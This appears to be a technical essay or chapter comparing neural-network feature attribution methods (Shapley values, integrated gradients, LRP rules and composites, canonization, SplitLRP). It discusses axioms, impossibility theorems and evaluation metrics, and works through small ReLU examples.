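The engineer and the surgeon want different things from a heatmap, and each could list them in advance. Some researchers think every choice between methods should start with a list of desired properties, written before anyone looks at a heatmap. One version of this approach uses axioms, which are conditions that an attribution must meet for every model and every input. Another treats the attribution as a simplified model of the network and measures how wrong its predictions are. The axioms lead to uniqueness theorems, which DTD lacks.

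### Shapley values

The oldest axioms come from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley asked how the players in a game should share a joint payoff. In attribution, the players are features and the payoff is the model's output. One also needs a value function $v(S)$, the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. A common choice replaces the absent features with values from a reference input and subtracts the output at the reference, so that $v(\emptyset) = 0$. Sarpong and Commey list four axioms:

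- Efficiency: the scores sum to $v(N)$, where $N$ is the set of all features.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set receive the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set receives zero.
- Linearity: if $v$ is a weighted sum of two value functions, the scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

Efficiency corresponds to conservation, and the attribution literature also calls it completeness. For $d$ features, only one formula satisfies all four axioms:

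$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

The bracket is the amount that feature $i$ adds to the set $S$. Its weight is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order, so the Shapley value is the average amount that $i$ adds across all orders.

The neuron $[x_1 - x_2]^+$ outputs 0 at the reference (0, 0) and 2 at (3, 1). If $x_1$ changes first, it adds 3, and $x_2$ then subtracts 1. If $x_2$ changes first, it adds nothing because the neuron stays off, and $x_1$ then adds 2. Averaged over the two orders, $x_1$ contributes 2.5 and $x_2$ contributes −0.5.

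The proof of uniqueness uses games whose value is 1 if every member of some set $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. By the dummy axiom, every player outside $T$ scores zero, and by symmetry and efficiency, each member of $T$ scores $1/|T|$. Every value function is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines the scores for every other game. The neuron's value function is 3 times the game for the first input alone minus the game for both inputs, so the scores are 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and −0.5, as before.

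Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating $v$ for all $2^d$ sets of features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible above 20 features. KernelSHAP, a widely used approximation, samples some of the sets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results.

### Integrated gradients

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017. For a baseline $x'$, the score of feature $i$ is

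$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big) \, dt$$

The integral is the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Completeness follows from the chain rule. At each point on this line, the output changes at a rate of $\sum_i (x_i - x_i') \, \partial f / \partial x_i$. Integrating this rate gives the total change, so the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$.

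Sarpong and Commey illustrate the benefit with $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. The output is 0.993, but the curve is nearly flat there, so gradient×input gives a score of only 0.034. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero recovers the full 0.993 because it includes the gradients earlier on the path, where most of the increase occurs.

The method satisfies efficiency, linearity and versions of the dummy and symmetry axioms for differentiable functions. It also satisfies implementation invariance, which requires two networks that compute the same function to have the same attributions. Sarpong and Commey report that these axioms, together with sensitivity, single out the straight-line path within a class of methods. They also report that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn added three more characterisations in 2025, and caution that every such result fixes the class and the path in advance.

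*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) points out that integrated gradients, though it takes less computation than Shapley values, covers only the segment between the reference and the input, while Shapley values cover many combinations of features. In a ReLU network without biases, the segment from the origin to the input lies in a single linear region, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline is the same as gradient×input and LRP-0, and is just as noisy.

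### The axioms and the propagation rules

Sarpong and Commey use a large table to compare explanation methods by the axioms they satisfy. According to them, LRP satisfies completeness, linearity and continuity unconditionally, while whether it satisfies the dummy axiom and implementation invariance depends on the rule. They do not credit it with symmetry. Small networks show that these entries need more qualification.

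*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) notes that completeness holds for most LRP rules in networks without biases. LRP-ε is an exception because it loses relevance by design. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) points out that LRP's layer-by-layer conservation is a particularly strong form of completeness. Integrated gradients, by contrast, conserves only the total.

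The z⁺-rule breaks the dummy axiom. Let the inputs be non-negative and let

$$h_1 = [x_1 + x_2]^+, \qquad h_2 = [x_2]^+, \qquad f = [h_1 - h_2]^+$$

The second input cancels, so $f = x_1$ everywhere. At (3, 1), the z⁺-rule passes the whole output of 3 to $h_1$, which divides it between the inputs in the ratio 3 to 1. The second input therefore receives 0.75, although it never affects the output. LRP-0 gives the correct scores, (3, 0), because the negative relevance of $h_2$ cancels the second input's share of the relevance of $h_1$.

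The z⁺-rule also violates linearity. If $f = x_1 - x_2$, a linear attribution with a zero baseline must assign $x_1$ to the first feature and $-x_2$ to the second, which is (3, −1) at our usual input. The z⁺-rule gives (2, 0).

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, attributes the failure of implementation invariance to custom propagation rules. Sarpong and Commey suggest that standard rules restore it in networks without biases. This is true of LRP-0, which equals gradient×input in such networks, but not of the z⁺-rule, which gave different scores to the earlier two-neuron network and its one-neuron equivalent.

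### Continuity and implementation invariance

In a 2019 chapter, Grégoire Montavon, first author on the DTD papers, compared gradient-based and propagation-based explanations on conservation, continuity and implementation invariance. Continuity means that if a small change in the input changes the output only a little, the scores should also change only a little.

The function $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ shows how a gradient-based attribution can fail. Its gradient is (1, 0) when the first input is larger and (0, 1) when the second is. At (3, 2.9), gradient×input gives (3, 0), and at (2.9, 3) it gives (0, 3). The output is 3 at both points, but all the credit moves from the first input to the second.

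To apply LRP, one has to write the maximum as a ReLU network. For non-negative inputs, there are several ways to do so:

$$\text{A:} \quad f = \tfrac{1}{2}[x_1 + x_2]^+ + \tfrac{1}{2}[x_1 - x_2]^+ + \tfrac{1}{2}[x_2 - x_1]^+$$

$$\text{B:} \quad f = [x_2]^+ + [x_1 - x_2]^+ \qquad\qquad \text{C:} \quad f = [x_1]^+ + [x_2 - x_1]^+$$

| Method | Scores at (3, 2.9) | Scores at (2.9, 3) |
|---|---|---|
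| Gradient×input, LRP-0 | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| z⁺-rule, network A | (1.55, 1.45) | (1.45, 1.55) |
| z⁺-rule, network B | (0.1, 2.9) | (0, 3) |
| z⁺-rule, network C | (3, 0) | (2.9, 0.1) |
| Shapley values, zero reference | (1.55, 1.45) | (1.45, 1.55) |

The z⁺-rule's heatmaps change smoothly with the input in each network, but they differ greatly across the three networks, even though all three compute the same function. The rule also violates symmetry in networks B and C. At (3, 3), it gives all the credit to the second input in one network and to the first input in the other. Gradient×input does not depend on the network's design, but its heatmaps change discontinuously with the input.

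Sarpong and Commey list integrated gradients as continuous because it averages the gradient. The second row is a counterexample. The path from the origin stays on one side of the line $x_1 = x_2$, so the gradient doesn't change along the path and averaging it doesn't remove the jump. They also list LRP as continuous without conditions, which is wrong because LRP-0 has the same jump.

Here, Shapley values are both continuous and independent of the implementation, so the two axioms are compatible. They conflict when one wants to satisfy both with a single backward pass. The concern about jumps has some empirical support. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that scores from gradient-based methods, which it takes to include LRP-ε, vary more between neighbouring features than scores from perturbation-based methods.

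### Attributions as shares of Taylor terms

The methods differ most in how they treat features that act jointly. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023), by Deng and colleagues, makes this difference explicit by expanding the model around a baseline $b$ beyond the first order. For two features, with $\Delta_i = x_i - b_i$ and all derivatives taken at $b$, the expansion begins

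$$f(x) = f(b) + f_1 \Delta_1 + f_2 \Delta_2 + \tfrac{1}{2} f_{11} \Delta_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} f_{22} \Delta_2^2 + f_{12} \Delta_1 \Delta_2 + \dots$$

Terms with a single feature are that feature's independent effects. Terms with several features, such as the last one shown, are interaction effects. If $T_k$ is the $k$-th term, each method computes

$$a_i = \sum_k w_{ik} \, T_k$$

and the methods differ in the weights $w_{ik}$, which set how much of each term goes to each feature.

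For the product $x_1 x_2$ with a baseline of zero, the expansion has a single term, the interaction. At (3, 1) it equals 3. Integrated gradients and Shapley values split it evenly, while gradient×input gives the full amount to each feature and so counts it twice. Occlusion, which sets one feature at a time to its baseline and records the drop in output, does the same. The function $x_1^2 x_2$, which equals 9 at this input, separates the methods further:

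| Method | Share of a term | $x_1 x_2$ | $x_1^2 x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order expansion at zero | None of the interactions | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient×input | The whole term, times the feature's exponent | (3, 3) | (18, 9) |
| Occlusion | The whole term to each feature in it | (3, 3) | (9, 9) |
| Integrated gradients | In proportion to the exponents | (1.5, 1.5) | (6, 3) |
| Shapley values | Equal shares | (1.5, 1.5) | (4.5, 4.5) |

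The last two rows both sum to 9. Choosing between them requires deciding whether a squared feature should get more credit for an interaction than a feature that enters only once, and the function doesn't determine the answer.

Earlier work showed that LRP-ε and the αβ-rule are first-order Taylor decompositions. Higher-order expansions are harder to apply to ReLU networks because all derivatives beyond the first are zero inside a linear region. For example, expanding $\max(x_1, x_2)$ around (1, 0) gives $x_1$, which estimates the value at (2, 5) as 2 rather than 5. The error of 3 comes from crossing the line $x_1 = x_2$, where the function switches from $x_1$ to $x_2$, and no term of the series captures that switch.

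### Explanations as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, judge attributions by how well they predict the network. An explanation in their framework is a simple model $g$, usually linear, fitted to the network around the input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the class of simple models, $\xi$ is a random perturbation of the input, and the distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ defines the neighbourhood. The loss $\ell$ compares either the outputs of $f$ and $g$ or their gradients. They prove that eight common methods fit $g$ to $f$ in this way.

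| Method | How it perturbs the input | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Adds Gaussian noise that shrinks to zero | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Adds Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| C-LIME | Adds Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients | Scales the whole input by a factor between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient×input | Scales the whole input by a factor close to 1 | Gradients |
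| LIME, KernelSHAP | Sets random groups of features to zero, weighting the groups differently | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Sets one feature at a time to zero | Changes in output |

For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at (3, 2.9), the gradient is (1, 0). SmoothGrad with a noise level of 1 gives about (0.53, 0.47), because the noise often makes the second input larger. Both summarize the function accurately, but they cover different distances around the point.

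Their no-free-lunch theorem generalizes this point. Let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the smallest worst-case error that any model in $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error on some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. The proof constructs this other neighbourhood as the line from $x_0$ to the input where the explanation's error is largest.

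A single ReLU, $[x]^+$, can be explained with a straight line. For inputs between −2 and 2, the line with the smallest maximum error is $0.5x + 0.5$, which is never wrong by more than 0.5. The tangent at $x = 1$ is exact for all positive inputs, but at −2 it is wrong by 2.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The neighbourhood where an explanation performs badly depends on the explanation and may lie far from any input the user cares about. The theorem does not disadvantage someone who already knows which perturbations matter. Han and colleagues acknowledge that once the neighbourhood is fixed, the best explanation is the one fitted to it.

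Han and colleagues propose choosing among methods by a rule called model recovery. If the network itself belongs to the class of simple models, the explanation should reproduce it exactly. For a linear model with continuous inputs, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights and pass. Integrated gradients, gradient×input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion return each weight times its input and fail, although Han and colleagues show how to modify the first two to pass. For binary inputs, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. None of the eight methods suits discrete inputs with more than two values.

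This rule conflicts with conservation, a property other researchers want, which requires attributions to sum to the model's output. For the linear model $x_1 - x_2$ at (3, 1), the rule requires (1, −1), which predicts the effect of small changes but does not sum to the output of 2. An attribution such as (3, −1) does. The rule therefore settles the choice only for people who want to predict changes, and someone who wants to divide up the output can reasonably ignore it.

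Han and colleagues tested their theory on data about life expectancy and home loans, using 100 test points in each comparison. The methods that return weight times input did best when features were perturbed by setting them to zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did best with added Gaussian noise. A perturbation test can therefore favour a method simply because both use the same kind of perturbation.

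The framework excludes LRP because LRP is not implementation invariant, and an approximation of a function should not depend on how the function is written. This blanket exclusion goes too far, because LRP-0 coincides with gradient×input, which the framework includes. One can also measure the approximation error of any heatmap once it has been computed, whatever the method.

### The baseline and the neighbourhood are choices too

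Such a measurement is easy for the neuron $[x_1 - x_2]^+$ at (3, 1). We can remove the first input, the second, or both by replacing them with a reference value. A heatmap predicts that the output will fall by the sum of the removed inputs' scores. The table gives the total squared error of the three predictions for each of two reference values.

| Method | Scores | Error, reference 0 | Error, reference 2 |
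|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0; integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (3, −1) | 1 | 8 |
| Shapley values, reference (0, 0) | (2.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Occlusion, reference (0, 0) | (2, −1) | 1 | 6 |
| z⁺-rule | (2, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| w²-rule; Shapley values and integrated gradients from (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 5 | 0 |

We can rank the methods by approximation error only after deciding what it means to remove an input, because the ranking depends on the reference value. With a reference of 0, the Shapley values have the lowest error and the w²-rule has the highest. With a reference of 2, the w²-rule has no error.

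The axioms don't determine the reference point either. Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy their axioms for every reference point, and the uniqueness theorems fix only the formula. For this neuron, integrated gradients from the baseline $(c, c)$ gives $(3 - c, \; c - 1)$, the same family of scores that DTD produces by varying the root point.

The choice of baseline can matter a great deal for images. With a black baseline, a black pixel has $x_i - x_i' = 0$ and always scores zero, even if the network's output depended on its being black. The blank area beside a handwritten 3, which LRP correctly marked as evidence, would disappear from the explanation. Expected gradients averages over many training images instead of using a single baseline, so the explanation depends on a dataset, as it does in PatternAttribution.

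Choosing a neighbourhood also means making an assumption about the data. Independent Gaussian noise treats every combination of small changes as equally relevant, including a heartbeat that reaches one sensor but not the other. An engineer with a broken sensor needs that combination included, although it never occurs in the surgeon's patients.

Sarpong and Commey accept this dependence and consider it a problem only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present one attribution as canonical. They propose a ten-item checklist that includes the baseline, the value function, the path and the axioms satisfied. The checklist would make published heatmaps easier to compare, but users would still have to decide which baseline to pick.

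### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) shows that two axioms, completeness and linearity, can make a method's scores useless for predicting how a model responds to changes. Many people have taken these axioms as a reason to trust a method.

A user sees a feature's score and wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model near the current input, such as whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. A method is complete if its scores sum to the output minus the average output over a baseline distribution. It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the same score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the standard software version of Shapley values, satisfy both properties.

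The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Then, for any test based on the score,

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

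where specificity and sensitivity are the worst-case rates of correct answers under the two hypotheses. Tossing a coin achieves 50% on both, and no test based on a complete and linear attribution is guaranteed to do better.

One feature is enough to see why. Compare two models at $x = 3$ with a baseline of 0:

$$f_A(x) = \tfrac{1}{3}[x]^+, \qquad f_B(x) = \big[ [x]^+ - 2\,[x - 2]^+ \big]^+$$

$f_A$ and $f_B$ are both 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each. But near the input, $f_A$ rises with $x$ while $f_B$ falls. The example extends to more features if the models ignore every feature except $x$, and linearity ensures that the extra features do not change the score.

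Because a worst-case result might not apply to the models that people train, Bilodeau and colleagues also study the family $ax^n - x$ with a random coefficient $a$. Under stated conditions, a complete and linear attribution differs in sign from the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. In experiments on eight datasets, with ten neural networks for each, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at deciding whether to raise or lower a feature and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

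The theorem limits what a user can infer from one kind of score, but it does not imply that two methods must disagree. Sarpong and Commey read it loosely when they summarise it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

Bilodeau and colleagues do not discuss LRP in their main argument, and its usual rules do not meet their definitions. The z⁺-rule breaks linearity, and its scores depend on the network as well as the function it computes. LRP-0 is not complete if the network has biases. Without biases, it is complete for a zero baseline, but the network can then compute only functions whose output doubles when all inputs double. This class of functions is too narrow for the second assumption.

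The z⁺-rule nevertheless has the weakness that the theorem describes. In a network with one input, any rule that conserves relevance must assign the whole output to that input. The z⁺-rule therefore scores the input 1 in both $f_A$ and $f_B$, whose biases are all zero or negative, as DTD requires. LRP-0 gives 1 for $f_A$ and −3 for $f_B$. The negative score shows that $f_B$ is decreasing, but LRP-0 can produce it only because it violates conservation.

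A defender of DTD can answer that its heatmaps compare the input with a root point and were never meant to predict the effect of small changes. For that comparison, the score of 1 is correct in both models. This seems right, but then users should not read a high score as a reason to increase a feature, or a score of zero as evidence that the network ignores it. To find out how the output responds to a feature, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature repeatedly and recording the output.

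### Work from 2025 and 2026

The impossibility theorem depends on how freely the model can vary away from the input, so an explanation can still give some information under stronger assumptions about the model. For the gradient and other explanations, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) compares all functions that match the model's prediction at one input with those that also match the explanation. The explanation is informative if the second group is less able to fit arbitrary labels at other inputs.

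The gradient at $x_0$ is uninformative if the model could be any polynomial, because some polynomial has the same value and gradient at $x_0$ and also fits any labels elsewhere. It is informative if the model's gradient is bounded and cannot change too quickly. Suppose the slope in some direction is 1 and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. Moving a distance $t$ in that direction then raises the output by at least $t - t^2$, which is positive for any distance below 1. Such a bound is not guaranteed for a ReLU network, because its gradient can jump at the next kink. To get one, we would need to know how far away the kinks are, or replace the network with a smoothed version and explain that.

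*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings of features rather than scores. It proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. A complete ranking leaves no pair of features undecided. The proof's main premise is that equally good models can rely on different features. If one model relies more on age and another more on years of employment, a faithful ranking has to order these two features differently for each model, but a stable one has to keep the same order. The paper includes a computer-checked version of the proof.

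This result matters to anyone who uses a heatmap to draw conclusions about the data, because retraining the network could reverse the ranking of two correlated features. It matters less for explaining one fixed network, since a different ranking after retraining may accurately describe the retrained network.

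## The case for choosing rules layer by layer and testing them

Even with the axioms and theorems, several heatmaps for the same network remain acceptable. LRP practitioners mostly respond by treating the propagation rules as adjustable settings. They use different rules in different layers, a combination they call a composite, and measure the quality of the resulting heatmaps. Samek and colleagues advise anyone with an objective measure of explanation quality to try various combinations of rules and constants and keep the one that scores best.

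### One rule for each part of the network

Montavon (2016), in *Tutorial*, a web page he revised in 2019 to accompany the overview *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, turned the overview's strategy for choosing rules into code for the image classifier VGG-16. From the output down, the rules are:

| Layers of VGG-16 | Rule |
|---|---|
| Three dense layers | LRP-0 |
| Upper six convolutional layers | LRP-ε, with ε a quarter of the typical size of $z_j$ in that layer |
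| Next six convolutional layers | γ-rule, γ = 0.25 |
| First convolutional layer | zᴮ-rule |

Samek and colleagues give reasons for this order. LRP-0 stays close to the function and its gradient, which helps only where the function is simple, as it is in the last few layers. Further down, the gradient becomes noisy, and LRP-ε dampens the noise. In the lower convolutional layers, many nonlinear steps lie between a pixel and the output, so the effects of individual pixels are hard to separate. Favouring positive contributions there assigns relevance to groups of pixels instead. The first layer needs its own rule because its inputs can be negative.

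The small network from the critique of DTD shows what a composite does. At the input (3, 1), its hidden neurons are $h_1 = [x_1 - x_2]^+ = 2$ and $h_2 = [x_1 + x_2]^+ = 4$, and its output is $f = [h_2 - h_1]^+ = 2$. Near this input, the network computes $2x_2$.

| Rule at the output neuron | Rule at the hidden neurons | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | LRP-0 | (0, 2) |
| LRP-0 | γ-rule, γ = 0.25 | (0.27, 1.73) |
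| LRP-0 | z⁺-rule | (1, 1) |
| z⁺-rule | z⁺-rule | (1.5, 0.5) |

With LRP-0 at the output, $h_1$ receives a relevance of −2, which cancels part of the first input's score in the layer below. Composites therefore keep some of the evidence against a class, whereas a uniform z⁺-rule discards it. LRP-0 throughout would be the better choice in a network this small, but it is noisy in deep networks, so a compromise is attractive there. DTD does not determine where LRP-0 should stop or how large γ should be.

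Published recipes also differ. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes a composite that uses LRP-0 or LRP-ε with a small ε in the dense layers and the αβ-rule in all the convolutional layers. Montavon's code passes relevance through max-pooling layers as if they computed an average, while Samek and colleagues give all of it to the largest activation.

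For the input layer, Kohlbrenner and colleagues mostly use the flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs. Each neuron in the first layer of VGG-16 takes input from only a 3 × 3 patch of pixels, so the rule blurs the heatmap by at most one pixel in each direction. An equal split across the whole image would instead give one of the two useless heatmaps from the first section. The flat rule also makes this step independent of how the pixels are encoded. Applying it to more layers gives a coarser heatmap, and if it is used in all the convolutional and pooling layers, the heatmap shows little more than the object's rough location.

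### Measuring whether composites help

Earlier papers had justified composites by how the heatmaps looked. Kohlbrenner and colleagues were the first to compare them quantitatively with uniform rules, using photographs in which people had drawn a box around each object. Their measures are

$$\mu = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}}, \qquad \mu_w = \mu \cdot \frac{S_{\text{tot}}}{S_{\text{in}}}$$

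where $R_{\text{in}}$ is the positive relevance inside the box, $R_{\text{tot}}$ is all the positive relevance, and $S_{\text{in}}$ and $S_{\text{tot}}$ are the areas of the box and the image. If a box covers a tenth of the image and receives 30% of the positive relevance, $\mu$ is 0.3 and $\mu_w$ is 3. The second measure therefore gives more weight to small objects.

They tested CaffeNet on about 10,000 PASCAL VOC 2007 images, which often show several kinds of object, and VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The comparison included guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals at every ReLU.

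| Method | VOC, $\mu$ | VOC, $\mu_w$ | ImageNet, $\mu$ | ImageNet, $\mu_w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at the input | 0.532 | 2.72 | 0.714 | 1.90 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 0.539 | 2.66 | 0.690 | 1.70 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 0.480 | 2.13 | 0.632 | 1.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.470 | 1.94 | 0.710 | 1.64 |
| αβ-rule throughout, α = 1 | 0.403 | 1.49 | 0.699 | 1.61 |
| Even heatmap | 0.322 | 1.00 | 0.547 | 1.00 |

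On VOC, the composites clearly perform best. Kohlbrenner and colleagues explain that the uniform αβ-rule tends to highlight every object in the image, regardless of the class being explained. They attribute LRP-0's poor result on ImageNet to the greater depth of VGG-16, which makes its gradients noisier.

The conclusion that composites clearly outperform the other methods is stronger than the ImageNet results support. With α = 1, the composite puts a slightly smaller share of its relevance inside the bounding box than the uniform αβ-rule does, and it scores higher only when small objects are given more weight. The best composite beats guided backpropagation by less than half a percentage point on $\mu$. Bounding boxes on ImageNet are large, so even a uniform heatmap scores 0.547, which leaves less room for methods to differ. The composite's advantage is largest when a heatmap has to separate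 one object from another.

Later experience suggests that the best rule depends on the network and the task. Samek and colleagues report that the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 throughout did better than a composite in quantitative tests on the image side of a network for CLEVR, a dataset of questions about objects in computer-generated scenes. They also suggest this rule as a first choice for an unfamiliar ReLU network because it has no constants to tune, although it scored lowest of all the LRP variants on VOC. They recommend LRP-ε for a text classifier.

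This variation is the main reason to search systematically. Pahde and colleagues did so in 2023, choosing rules and constants by their scores on evaluation metrics. Binder and colleagues' perturbation tests covered newer networks, including the transformer SwinV2-T, and their supplement shows heatmaps from a γ-rule with an automatically tuned constant. Many users will skip the search because Zennit, a software library for LRP, includes a ready-made composite called EpsilonPlusFlat.

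### Folding in batch normalisation

Before anyone compares rules, the network itself may need rewriting. Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which standardise each neuron's total during training. After training, such a layer only subtracts a stored mean $m$, multiplies by a constant $s$ (a learned scale divided by the stored standard deviation) and adds a learned offset $t$. One can therefore merge it with the linear layer before it:

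$$s \Big( \sum_i x_i w_i + b - m \Big) + t \; = \; \sum_i x_i \, (s \, w_i) + \big( s \, (b - m) + t \big)$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear layer with weights $s \, w_i$ and a new bias. This kind of rewriting, called canonization, leaves the function unchanged but can change the heatmap.

For example, take inputs of 3 and 1, weights of 1 and −4, and no bias, so that the linear layer gives −1. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean of −3 and does nothing else, and the neuron outputs 2. We explain this output using the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which counts only positive contributions:

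- In the merged layer, the first input contributes 3 and the bias contributes 3. Each receives half of the relevance, so the inputs score (1, 0).
- In the separate layers, the batch normalisation layer receives −1 from below and has a bias of 3. The bias takes all the relevance, so the inputs score (0, 0).

LRP-0 gives (3, −4) in both cases because the division by the intermediate total cancels. The problem therefore affects the rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently, which composites use in convolutional layers. LRP-ε has a similar problem because each extra layer loses more relevance.

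Samek and colleagues merge these layers after training and before running LRP. In their CLEVR network, batch normalisation comes after the ReLU, so they have to merge it with the next convolution. The merge is exact because the network does not pad its images. With zero padding, the merged layer would give slightly different results at the image border, since the padding never passes through batch normalisation.

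Canonization ensures that two people explaining the same trained network start from the same layers. It does not restore implementation invariance in general, because the z⁺-rule can also give different scores to equivalent networks without batch normalisation.

### Splitting the network in two

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, rewrite the network far more drastically. They split a trained ReLU network into two networks whose outputs never fall when an input rises, and whose difference equals the original output. The split relies on the identity

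$$\max(0, \, u - v) = \max(u, v) - v$$

Write each layer's weights as $W = P - N$, where neither $P$ nor $N$ has negative entries, and its inputs as $a = p - n$. The two streams then compute

$$u = Pp + Nn, \qquad v = Np + Pn$$

and pass on $\max(u, v)$ as the new $p$ and $v$ as the new $n$. For the neuron with inputs (3, 1) and weights (1, −1), we can start with $p = (3, 1)$ and $n = (0, 0)$. This gives $u = 3$ and $v = 1$, so the streams pass on 3 and 1, and their difference is the neuron's output of 2.

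SplitLRP applies LRP-ε with a tiny ε to this pair of streams. No weight is negative, so the near-cancellations that make LRP-0 unstable cannot occur. However, the method starts from the positive stream's output for the class, and its scores sum to that value rather than to the output that users want to explain. In the example, they would sum to 3, although the neuron outputs 2.

Zimmermann and Loho compared it with the γ-rule at γ = 0.25 on photographs with exact object outlines. They used 50 images to choose settings, including the layer at which to read the heatmap, and 566 to test them. The table gives some of their VGG-16 results. "Share in object" is the fraction of the total score inside the outline, and "top pixel in object" is how often the highest-scoring pixel lies there. Pixel flipping replaces the highest-scoring fifth of the pixels with the image's average colour and adds up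 the fall in the logit. Sensitivity measures how much the heatmap changes when the input changes slightly, so lower values are better.

| Heatmap | Share in object | Top pixel in object | Pixel flipping | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP, layer 7 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 2.29 | 0.87 |
| SplitLRP, layer 26 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 1.47 | 0.28 |
| γ-rule, input layer | 0.62 | 0.68 | 1.92 | 0.52 |
| γ-rule, layer 14 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 2.26 | 0.49 |
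| Object outline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 | – |
| Random scores | 0.43 | 0.46 | 1.59 | – |

SplitLRP places its top pixel on the object more often than the γ-rule does. At layer 7 it matches the γ-rule's best pixel-flipping result, but only 9% of its total score falls inside the object. At layer 26 that share is normal and the heatmap is stable, but it does worse than random scores at pixel flipping. (The 9% comes from signed scores, which can cancel, so it is not strictly comparable with the 59%, which comes from absolute values.)

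On ResNet-18, the second network, the γ-rule beats SplitLRP on all six of the paper's measures when both heatmaps come from the first convolutional layer. According to the abstract, the paper improves on the state of the art for both networks in every category of metric. That claim fits SplitCAM, a companion method that multiplies activations by modified gradients, better than it fits SplitLRP.

### Disagreement between the metrics

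The object outline in the table contains no information about the network. It has perfect localisation scores but does much worse than random scores at pixel flipping. Random removal probably does so well because it scatters altered pixels across the image, which makes it unlike anything in the training data. The logit can fall because the image looks strange, even if the network has lost little of the evidence it was using.

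Even two tests of faithfulness can give opposite results on whether a method is better than chance. Zimmermann and Loho also report selectivity, which alters pixels smoothly instead of masking them. Integrated gradients did better than random scores at pixel flipping, 1.85 to 1.59, but worse on selectivity, where lower is better, 4.84 to 3.57. The same reversal occurred on ResNet-18.

A small network shows how unfamiliar inputs can cause such reversals. Suppose that the first input exceeds the second throughout the training data, and that training produced

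$$f(x) = [x_1 - x_2]^+ + 10 \, [x_2 - x_1]^+$$

The second term is zero on all the training data, so training did not determine its size. At (3, 1) the network outputs 2. The next table gives the output after we replace one input.

| Replacement value | First input replaced | Second input replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |

With a replacement value of 0, removing the second input gives a lower output, so a heatmap that ranks the second input first scores better on the test. With a value of 1, the opposite ranking scores better. The network's output does jump to 10 at (0, 1), but that doesn't matter to someone who wants to know how the network treats the inputs it normally receives.

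One remedy is to retrain the network on altered images so that they become familiar, but the test then evaluates a different network. Another is to fill the removed region with realistic content, which keeps the image plausible. However, that content may carry information about what was removed, and the result also depends on how the content is generated. A more modest option is to repeat the test with several replacement values, which at least shows whether the ranking of explanation methods depends on the value chosen.

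Localisation scores don't require altered images, but using them assumes that the network relies on the object. Samek and colleagues mention a competition-winning classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. A faithful heatmap for that classifier would highlight the tag and get a lower localisation score than a misleading heatmap that outlined the horse.

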